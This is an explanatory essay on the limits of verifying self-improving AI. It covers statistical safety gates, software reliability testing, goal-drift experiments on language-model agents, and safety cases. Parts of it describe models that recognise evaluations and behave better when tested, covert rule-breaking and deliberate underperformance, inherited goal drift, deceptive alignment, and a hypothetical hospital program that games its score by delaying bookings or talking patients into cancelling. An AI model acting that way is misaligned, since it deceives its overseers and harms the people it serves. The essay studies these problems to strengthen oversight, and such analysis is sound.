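The loss in this chain requires no sampling error, self-reference or attempt to fool the gate. Feng and colleagues studied comparing each version with all earlier ones as a remedy for bio-creep, but that would not help here because every version beats all its predecessors on the measured score. A single evaluation that allowed three minutes per problem would show the loss at once, which is why Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a larger time limit. They leave open how much a system could lose between such tests if it adapted to the schedule.

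Whether the chain is a decline depends on how much late answers are worth. If the hospital needs each schedule within a minute, the fifth version is the best. The example is a problem only for someone who values late answers but left them out of the score, usually because waiting for them took too long.

### Finite risk and unlimited improvement

The impossibility proof relied on programs that can run forever and candidates that can predict the gate. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that even without these, a gate faces a severe limit because its evidence is uncertain. This single-author preprint from March 2026 still discusses how to divide the text for journal submission, which suggests that no journal had reviewed it, so the argument needs checking step by step.

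Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the *n*-th change if that change is unsafe. Let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the chance that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens asks for a gate with

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … infinite

The finite sum of the risks leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change, by the earlier rule about shrinking risks. If the true positive rates have an infinite sum, the gate never stops letting safe changes through.

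To connect the two rates, let L be the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, which is how many times likelier that evidence is from a safe change than from an unsafe one. Let A be 1 when the evidence leads the gate to accept and 0 when it does not. If we take averages over unsafe changes,

δ = average of A

TPR = average of L × A

The second line is valid only if every kind of evidence that a safe change can produce could also come from an unsafe one. Scrivens assumes this overlap throughout. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, then gives for any α above 1

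TPR ≤ (average of L^α)^(1/α) × (average of A)^(1 − 1/α)

or, with C for the first factor and β for 1 − 1/α,

TPR ≤ C × δ^β

C is larger when stronger evidence of safety is possible, and the argument works only if C is finite. Because β is less than 1, TPR can fall more slowly than δ, but the inequality still forces TPR towards zero as δ goes to zero.

Suppose that the evidence is a single number with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and that its average is one standard deviation higher for safe changes than for unsafe ones. With α = 3, C is about 2.72 and β is 2/3. Let the false-acceptance rate for the *k*-th change be 1% divided by *k*². The true positive rates then add up to at most

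2.72 × 0.01^(2/3) × (1 + 1/2^(4/3) + 1/3^(4/3) + …) ≈ 0.45

If the system proposed safe changes forever, this gate would accept fewer than one of them on average. The average total is also finite, though it may be larger, for any schedule of the form c/n^p with *p* above 1, as long as C is finite for a large enough α.

Scrivens acknowledges an exception. If the rates fall more slowly, for instance in proportion to 1/(n × (ln n)²), their sum is still finite, but the inequality no longer forces the true positive rates to have a finite sum. With normally distributed evidence, the best possible test meets both conditions on this schedule, so the claim that no classifier can satisfy both is too strong. There is still a limit on how quickly accepted improvements can build up.

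### How good the evidence is

Scrivens calculates that limit exactly for normally distributed evidence. Let Δ be the separation, the number of standard deviations between the averages for safe and unsafe changes. The best test accepts whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold, by a classical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The engineers set the threshold so that unsafe changes pass with probability δ. Safe changes then pass with probability

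TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose the gate makes N decisions and its false-acceptance rates may add up to B. This curve bends downwards, so an unequal split of the budget would lose more at the strict decisions than it gained at the lenient ones. The best plan is to give every decision B/N, and the true positive rates then add up to

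N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

For a million decisions, the formula gives the following totals:

| Separation Δ | Budget B = 1 | Budget B = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 87 | about 2 |
| 3 | about 40,000 | about 4,500 |
| 5 | about 600,000 | about 270,000 |

Scrivens compares the figure of 87 with about 500,000 for a gate based on verification, and concludes that safety gates should rely on verification, not classification. The comparison depends almost entirely on setting the separation Δ to 1. If Δ were 5 and the budget stayed the same, the statistical gate would do better.

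In the companion paper *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091 on three simulated robots, much worse than 1. At those values, the formula allows fewer than two acceptances in a million decisions with a budget of 1. But the classifiers in the paper's main experiment judged a controller from its parameters, or from summaries such as their average size, without ever running it. Unsurprisingly, this reveals little about whether a robot will hit an obstacle. When Scrivens gave three other gates full access to the simulations, two of them made no false acceptances in 200 steps and still accepted many safe changes. They needed far more computation because they were in effect carrying out the full safety check each time.

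The companion paper also reports that all eighteen classifiers tested on the main example fail the two conditions. This adds little to the theorem, because any classifier with a fixed threshold, however good, has a roughly constant error rate, so its total errors must eventually exceed any finite budget. In a separate test with simulated evidence, the best classifier accepted 86.4% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it counted as a failure for the same reason.

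A gate that can collect more evidence can increase its separation. Suppose one trial run of a candidate gives a separation of only 0.1. The average of *m* independent runs has a separation of 0.1 × √m, so 100 runs give a separation of 1 and 2,500 runs give 5. Raising the separation from 1 to 5, and so the number of acceptances from 87 to 600,000, would take 25 times as much testing per decision.

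Scrivens extends the theorem to distributions that change over time, but only by assuming a fixed ceiling on how informative the evidence can become. Without that ceiling, a gate can meet both conditions by using more evidence as the series goes on. Under the same schedule of 1% divided by *k*², a gate with enough evidence to accept half of all safe changes at every decision needs a separation of 2.33 at the first decision, 7.65 at the millionth and 9.26 at the billionth. The number of runs grows with the square of the separation, so the millionth decision needs about 11 times as many runs as the first, and the billionth about 16 times as many.

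More runs help only if unsafe changes eventually look different from safe ones. Suppose that one unsafe change in a thousand behaves exactly like a safe change in every test the engineers can devise. The gate has to accept these as often as it accepts safe changes, so δ is at least TPR/1,000, and therefore

sum of TPR ≤ 1,000 × sum of δ

With a budget of 1, the true positive rates can never total more than 1,000, no matter how long each test lasts or how the engineers divide the budget. This limit is stricter than Scrivens's because it has no exception for slowly falling rates and extra evidence does not loosen it. A system that behaves well only while engineers are testing it would belong to that one in a thousand.

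### How often unsafe changes come up

None of these totals is the hospital's actual risk. A budget of 1 means one expected false acceptance only if all million proposals are unsafe, and the figure of 87 acceptances assumes that all of them are safe. If a share *u* of the proposals is unsafe and the gate applies the same rates throughout,

expected unsafe acceptances = u × sum of δ

expected safe acceptances = (1 − u) × sum of TPR

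Suppose one proposal in a thousand is unsafe and the hospital will tolerate one expected unsafe acceptance in a million proposals. The false-acceptance rates across the million proposals can then add up to 1,000 instead of 1. Even at a separation of 1, the gate would accept about 18,000 safe changes. If only one proposal in a million were unsafe, the gate could meet the same target by accepting everything.

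Improving the source of the proposals can therefore do as much as improving the gate. In the companion paper's main experiment, the proposals were random changes to a working controller, and about 81% of them made it unsafe. A system that understands its own design should make fewer unsafe proposals by accident, but it could make many more deliberately. The engineers would need evidence about *u* before relying on it, and that evidence would have to remain valid as the system changed. Without such evidence, they must allow for the possibility that every proposal is unsafe, and so they should use B.

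### Staying close to a known safe point

The gate that Scrivens recommends starts from a robot controller that engineers have already checked on a fixed list of scenarios. Let *m* be the smallest distance between the robot's path and any obstacle in those scenarios. Let K be a number such that moving the parameters by a distance *s* shifts the path by at most K × s. (Mathematicians call K a Lipschitz constant.) The gate accepts a new controller only if its parameters lie within a distance

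r = m/K

of the original. The path then shifts by less than *m*, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle in any listed scenario. The check takes a single distance calculation, and if *m* and K are correct it never accepts a controller that is unsafe in those scenarios.

This gate also gives a yes-or-no answer, so the bound would apply if the evidence from safe and unsafe changes overlapped. It does not apply because no unsafe controller lies that close to the original. A trained classifier that used the same distance as its evidence could avoid the bound for the same reason. Avoiding it depends on having some evidence that an unsafe change cannot produce, not on whether the method is called verification or classification.

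The drawback is that the changes have to be small. In the main experiment, a network with 240 parameters steered a simulated robot around three obstacles, and the permitted distance was 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 random changes, with no false acceptances. However, Scrivens had made these changes about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. They all fell within the safe distance, so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well. When the changes were as large as those the classifiers judged, this gate accepted none.

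To go further, engineers must run the full check on a new controller and measure a new safe distance around it. Scrivens did this ten times in a row and improved the robot's performance by about 10%. In the run reported in detail, the margin *m* shrank from 0.357 to 0.050, which left less room for further changes. On a simulated arm, the margin grew. But when Scrivens added obstacles around the arm, one run out of five produced six false acceptances in 400 checks, which would have been impossible with correct values of *m* and K. K was an estimate in these runs. Scrivens also derived provable values for networks of up to 17,408 parameters, but for the largest network the provable safe distance was about 770 times smaller than the estimated one.

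Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The changes affected only 147,456 added parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after a short period of training. All 50 random changes inside the permitted distance were safe, and the reported true positive rate was 0.352.

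Fifty successes out of fifty are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 6%, so any claim of zero false acceptances has to rest on K. K was again estimated, from 100 random directions with a safety factor of five. Together with a margin of 16.31, that estimate implies a safe distance of about 97, but Scrivens capped the distance at 2.53. Of 100 changes tested outside the cap, eight were unsafe, and if any of those lay within 97, the estimate of K was too low. The rate of 0.352 is the 50 safe changes inside the cap divided by all 142 safe changes in the test, so it reflects how many changes of each kind Scrivens chose to try. A model could also become willing to help with a crime while its perplexity barely changed.

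The companion paper uses a test closer to what people mean by safety. Scrivens applied a similar gate to 200 training steps of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The full safety check consisted of ten adversarial prompts. The gate accepted 158 steps on distance alone, and the model passed the full check on the other 42. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks, and the final version did not meet the safety standard.

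## How much testing can show about goal drift

A safety check of ten prompts, like the one Scrivens used for Qwen2.5-7B, can show very little. Suppose a model would fail a share *p* of all such prompts. It then passes *n* independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that would make so clean a result less than 5% likely. The largest *p* that they cannot rule out is the 95% upper bound, which satisfies

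(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model passes all n test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model that passes 3,000 prompts may therefore still fail one in a thousand. For ten prompts the exact bound is 26%, so a model that passes all ten might still fail about one in four.

To keep the total risk over a billion modifications to 1%, the risk per modification must be below 10⁻¹¹. Showing this by testing would take 3 × 10¹¹ trials without a failure, or about 9,500 years at one trial a second. Each trial would have to be a modification, so a day of running a modified program would not count. Even the hospital's figure of one corrupted rewrite in ten thousand would take 30,000 clean rewrites to establish, thirty times as many as the hospital expects its program to make.

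### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met the same arithmetic when they put computers in control of aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. This is less strict than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

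A program doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and its failures look random only because the inputs that expose them arrive unpredictably. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) used this to work out how long a test would take. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, the average time to a failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

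Testing takes less time if the system handles few cases in real use and engineers can test each one quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, which takes a tenth of a second to test, would need only 1.32 years of testing. They didn't consider such systems further because a flight controller takes ten or more inputs a second, but the hospital's daily schedule is a case of this kind. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then about the simulator and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was right.

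Engineers could also remove faults as they find them and extrapolate the trend in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, which leaves the ones that rarely cause any. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

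Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a long clean record entitles someone to expect. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, and the program then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

It therefore has even odds of lasting as long again. A similar rule holds for counted trials. After 999 good rewrites, the chance that the next one is good is 1,000/1,001, but the chance that the next thousand are all good is only one half.

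An observer with good reasons for trust can start from a stronger belief, but the final confidence then comes mostly from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failing, and is prepared to test it for a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

Redundancy does not remove the need for extensive testing. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were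 independent. Some inputs are harder to handle, so different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Engineers could measure how often versions fail together, but showing that this almost never happens takes as much testing as the original problem did. The hospital would gain even less by requiring three copies of its program to approve each rewrite, because the copies share their code.

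None of this sets one numerical limit for all systems. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that others had wrongly credited them with a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The lowest failure probability anyone can claim depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do.

### The probability of perfection

Evidence can also support the claim that the program has no relevant fault at all. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that proofs and good engineering practice bear on this claim, not on any particular failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long people use it. They avoid "correct" because engineers judge correctness against detailed written requirements, which may be wrong.

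Nobody can be certain that a system is perfect, but people can estimate the probability that it is. If that probability is 99.9%, the chance that the system ever fails is at most 0.1%, no matter how many times people use it. Yudkowsky valued this property in proof. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* gives the chance that a system never fails in its lifetime as one of two main reasons to use such probabilities.

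The other reason concerns systems with a backup, which is the case Littlewood and Rushby analysed. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was free of faults. The secondary one is much simpler and does not depend on software. Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails when the plant needs it, and p_B the chance that the simple one is not perfect. Then

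P(both fail when needed) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs would be a mistake, because an emergency that makes one fail is more likely to make the other fail. Here, though, p_B is the probability that the simple system has a fault at all, not the rate at which it fails. For given values of p_A and p_B, a failure of the complex system today provides no information about whether the simple one has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby also pessimistically assume that a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does.

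In practice people are unsure of both values, and one mistake could undermine both. The designers of both systems might, for example, have misunderstood which conditions in the reactor are dangerous. This would be a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault makes several safeguards fail together. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such faults:

P(both fail when needed) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

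They consider 10⁻⁴ about the lowest value of p_A that random testing can feasibly support, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. With these values and a p_B of one in a hundred, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Making p_B ten times smaller lowers the total only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because nearly all the risk then comes from C.

How much passing tests raises the probability of perfection depends on how often a faulty system would fail them. Suppose the hospital's engineers think there is a 90% chance that their gate is perfect, and it then passes 1,000 tests. If a faulty gate would fail one test in a hundred, the chance of a fault drops from 10% to about five in a million. If it would fail only one in a million, the chance drops only to 9.99%. A valid proof covers rare cases as well as common ones, so it can raise the probability of perfection even when testing barely does. After such a proof, the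 remaining doubt is mostly about whether the specification captures every critical failure.

A single failure in testing disproves the claim that a channel is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby then require engineers to replace the whole channel. A self-modifying program replaces itself at every rewrite, so each version would need a new argument. The idea therefore suits fixed parts of a system, such as the hospital's gate, much better than the program the gate checks.

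### Three premises behind every test

Test results apply to real use only if

- people use the same system that the engineers tested,
- the situations in use come from the same distribution as the tests, and
- the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

A self-modifying system violates the first premise by design. Littlewood and Strigini discussed a simpler case, in which engineers repair a fault in a program. The repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time afterwards. They report that for some large systems, the next repair eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good.

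Outside software, engineers can build trust by making one small improvement at a time and leaving each in service until it has a convincing record. Suppose the hospital did this and required 3,000 days without a failure from each version, enough to bound the failure rate at 0.1% per day. The 999 rewrites would then take about 8,200 years. The hospital could instead test the procedure that produces the rewrites, but that procedure would then have to stay the same, and a self-improving system usually improves it too. Butler and Finelli noted that a failure rate that changes over time takes even more testing, because engineers have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

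New situations break the second premise. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that reliability always belongs to a program in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another. Let *s* be the share of situations in use that belong to a kind the tests left out. After *n* clean tests,

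failure rate in use ≤ (1 − s) × 3/n + s

If 1% of situations are of a new kind, testing on the old kinds cannot bring this bound below 1%. Self-modification can increase *s*, because people tend to give a more capable version new kinds of work.

### Systems that recognise tests

The third premise fails if a system can recognise a test and behaves better when it does. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations.

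However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when OpenAI and Apollo Research increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

The effect on a bound is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a system recognises a share *r* of tests and always behaves well in those. In the other tests, and in real use, it fails at a rate *p*. Only the unrecognised tests provide evidence about *p*, so after *n* clean tests the upper bound is about

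3 / (n × (1 − r))

If the system recognises 99% of tests, 3,000 clean results count as only 30, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 10%. If it recognises every test, the results give no bound. Observed rates above zero need the same correction. If a model recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in every test it recognised, an observed rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 4% in real use. These shares are invented, and the difficulty is finding *r*. Engineers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but it may also recognise one without saying so. A later version may be better at recognising tests than the version they used to measure *r*.

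### Drift within a conversation

Most direct measurements of goal drift concern a language model whose parameters stay fixed while its context changes. The context is the text of the instructions, messages and actions so far, which the model reads before each new step. An agent that works for a long time, or takes over from another, has such a record too, though a change in context is not self-modification.

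Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received news articles and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but no instruction to switch. The messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, for example by pointing out that higher profits would help pension funds.

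The main drift score compares how an agent spends its money with and without this pressure. If it puts 80% of its budget into suitable companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. When agents were simply told their goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. Adding an explicit instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

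In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters, then notice for itself when to return to reducing emissions for the last ten. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a drifting investment in 240 runs, though under the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell its old holdings.

If all 240 runs had been alike, the absence of drifting investments would put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the chance of one per run. But the runs were split across different conditions, and with only 20 runs in each, the bound rises to 14%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first made drifting investments after a change of context, when it continued runs that GPT-4o mini had begun.

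Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of drift by changing what filled the temporary phase. When they replaced that content with a single word fragment repeated to the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text, drift grew with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

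Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They ran each condition ten times. With profit as the goal, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. They then let the same models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason at length before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the assigned goal.

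All these takeovers continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so they show that inherited drift can happen, but not how often it would happen with other records. Preliminary results from a second simulated setting, a hospital emergency department, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the environment. A model's obedience in one test was also a poor guide to its behaviour in another. When the initial instructions and a later user message stated opposite goals, Qwen3-235B followed the initial instructions more reliably than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among those that inherited drift.

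This matters for self-modification because a new version may use its predecessor's records. Suppose version 41 of the hospital program uses version 40's past decisions as examples. The engineers might test version 41 with an empty record and find nothing wrong, then see it start delaying bookings on its first day of use.

### Drift over repeated improvement

*SAHOO* (2026), by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, comes closer to self-improvement. Their system used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering. In each of up to 20 cycles, the system evaluated the model's answer and put the results into a new prompt asking for a better one. Average quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% in truthfulness. According to the appendix, the cycles change the prompt, so the results provide no direct evidence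 about rewriting code or parameters.

To measure drift, Sahoo and colleagues compared each answer with the model's first one:

index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the spread of answers + 0.21 × change in format + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

Sahoo and colleagues used a small calibration set to set an alarm threshold of 0.44 on the Goal Drift Index, and the averages for the three subjects were between 0.32 and 0.35. The index measures changes in text rather than goals. A model that corrects a wrong answer will usually raise its score, and so will one that makes the same answer twice as long. A model that adopted a new goal but happened to give the same answers would score zero. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge one related weakness, that comparison with the first version cannot reveal a goal that was wrong from the start.

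The results over time are also hard to interpret. The main text reports an average upward slope of 0.0509 in the index. If that is the rise per cycle, a task that started at zero and followed the average would pass the threshold in the ninth cycle, but the plotted averages level off below it after three to five cycles. The paper also gives two figures for the share of tasks that settled before the limit, 27.5% and 91.5%, and only the second matches its reported count of 173 out of 189. *SAHOO* is therefore weak evidence about how drift would develop even in this setting.

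To measure drift caused by changes to a model's parameters, researchers have to train the model and test each new version. Scrivens did this with Qwen2.5-7B, but checked only the model's answers to adversarial prompts. A model that resists pressure while its parameters are fixed may stop resisting after such training, because the training can alter whatever produced the resistance.

### From tens of steps to thousands

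Ten runs of 30 steps without drift make 300 clean steps. If the chance of drift is the same at every step, the 95% upper bound is about 1% per step. But an agent with a 1% chance of drifting at each step would almost certainly drift within 1,000 steps:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

So Menon and colleagues' finding of no drift in the newer models is consistent both with agents that never drift and with agents that nearly always drift eventually.

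To bring the bound for 1,000 steps down to 1%, researchers need about 300,000 clean steps. They could collect these in 10,000 runs of 30 steps or in 300 runs of 1,000. The short runs support the conclusion only if the risk at step 900 is the same as at step 20. The long runs don't need this assumption because each one tests all 1,000 steps directly.

There are good reasons not to assume that the risk of drift is constant. In the experiments by Arike and colleagues, drift increased with the length of the temporary phase. Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that performs perfectly for 917 steps and then earns nothing. The risk could also fall over time if an agent that has kept to its goal continues to imitate its earlier behavior. Thirty steps of testing cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

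A long test run of a self-modifying system has to include its modifications. To bound the chance of drift over 999 rewrites at 1%, the hospital would need 300 independent copies of its program to each complete all 999 without drifting. This might be feasible in a simulator, but the result would hold only if the real program rewrote itself by the same process and in the same kind of world.

### When changed behaviour is not a changed goal

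All these experiments measure behaviour, which can change for reasons other than a change in goal. Arike and colleagues say they make no claims about what happens inside the models, and they studied only goals given in an agent's instructions, not ones it may have acquired in training.

Some of the inherited drift looks like a failure to carry out the right goal. After one takeover, most models in the study by Menon and colleagues correctly identified profit as their goal and put all new money into profitable companies. They still scored badly because they did not sell the environmental shares that GPT-4o mini had bought. Unclear instructions explain other cases. GPT-5 mini often failed to follow the goal perfectly after a takeover, but consistently followed it perfectly once the instructions stated that the whole budget included existing holdings.

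Unchanged behaviour can be misleading too. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Someone who looked only for changes in behaviour would have called them stable, even though they were no longer following their instructions.

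Engineers can test these explanations by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. Suppose the hospital's engineers find that version 40 confirms bookings late. They could make the clock start with the doctor's referral again, so that late confirmation no longer improves the score. If an ordinary bug caused the delay, it should continue. A program that was pursuing a low measured waiting time should stop delaying, and may find another way to lower the figure, such as sending messages that persuade patients to cancel. This test is not conclusive, because a program with the wrong goal may fail to find another way, and one that detects the experiment may avoid using it.

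## Safety cases and the confidence they support

A *safety case* is a structured argument, drawing on several sources of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Engineers can't tell from a single test whether version 40 of the program has the wrong goal, but they can combine the result with other evidence, such as how they built the program and what staff would notice if it misbehaved.

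*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the top claim the developer has to establish. In the paper's example, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 10⁻⁷ or more. The argument repeatedly breaks the top claim into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. The scope lists the assumptions, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. They presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

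### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. At the time, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport usually showed that a product was safe by following detailed design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company could obey every rule without asking what else might go wrong. To make a safety case, a company had to explain why its particular system was safe. The method spread to defence and aerospace, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn up in one standard notation.

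Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and review.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed using the method for advanced AI and pointed to its use in six British industries. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. In established practice, engineers start the case when they start designing the system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They test aircraft engines, for instance by firing birds at them, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design. AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to argue that a finished model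 is safe to release because nobody found a serious problem with it. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers cannot appeal to the safety record of the older industries unless they adopt those industries' methods.

It is unclear how much a fuller record of development would help establish an AI's goals. An aircraft designer can calculate the load a wing will bear, but a developer who has recorded every decision about training data may still be unable to work out what goals the resulting network will pursue. The record would therefore be weaker evidence for an AI's goals than for a wing's strength.

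Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case for deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. For each danger, they want evidence from development, release and the period after release. The developer then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Their example of risk reduction is OpenAI and Apollo Research's training against covert actions. The tests may understate the risk that remains after this training, because the models often recognised that they were being tested.

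### A safety case about drift

Suppose the hospital wants to run version 41 for a month without further changes. The top claim could be that the chance of version 41 harming a patient that month because its goals have drifted is below one in ten thousand. The engineers might offer three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | A possible defeater | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month will resemble the simulated months | Past admissions and the hospital's plans | A nearby hospital closes | 0.95 |
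| In the simulator, the program stays within the limit | A million simulated days without a harmful decision | The scoring overlooks some kinds of harm | 0.90 |
| The program behaves in use as it does in the simulator | Simulated reruns of real days give the same decisions | The program can tell a rerun from a real day | 0.90 |

A million days is about 33,000 months, which is just enough to support a limit of one in ten thousand under the rule for clean test results.

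A defeater can also apply to the inference from the sub-claims to the top claim. If version 41 writes messages to patients and the simulator leaves messages out, all three sub-claims could be true while the program talks patients into cancelling operations they need. The engineers could repair the argument by adding a sub-claim about messages, but reviewers would then have one more claim to doubt.

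Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call this a trustworthiness argument, meaning that the system won't do harm even though it could. They contrast it with inability and control arguments. An inability argument is that the system could not do serious harm if it tried, perhaps because urgent operations are never on its list. A control argument is that people would stop it in time, for example because a nurse reviews each day's schedule. These two kinds can be easier to support, but they support only the claim that drift would do little damage, and give no reason to think that the goals are still the original ones.

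### Combining confidence

If the three sub-claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

Often nobody knows whether they are independent. It is still possible to bound the answer. The doubts about the three sub-claims are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, and the chance that at least one sub-claim is false cannot exceed their sum. It also cannot be smaller than the largest single doubt. Therefore

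1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.75 ≤ P(all three true) ≤ 0.90

The probability that all the sub-claims are true is 0.75 if no two are ever false together. It rises to 0.90 if the doubts overlap completely, meaning that both sub-claims with probability 0.90 are false whenever any sub-claim is false. Some overlap is likely here, because a program that recognises the simulator could produce misleading results there and also behave differently in use.

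Barrett and colleagues used two calculations from Assurance 2.0, an existing method for building and assessing safety cases. One multiplies the confidence in each component, and the other, the "sum of doubts", adds up the doubt about each. They applied both to a small part of a case about whether a model would help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but each needed a confidence of about 99.3% for the part as a whole to reach 95%. If a full case had seventy components, the sum of doubts would require about 99.93% for each to reach the same overall confidence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach such levels, especially for claims about the future.

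If the three sub-claims imply the top claim, the hospital's 0.77 means that the top claim is at least 77% likely to be true. The top claim may still be true when a sub-claim is false, since a program that recognises the simulator might have good goals. The remaining 23% is therefore the chance that the argument fails to rule out dangerous drift, not the chance that drift occurs.

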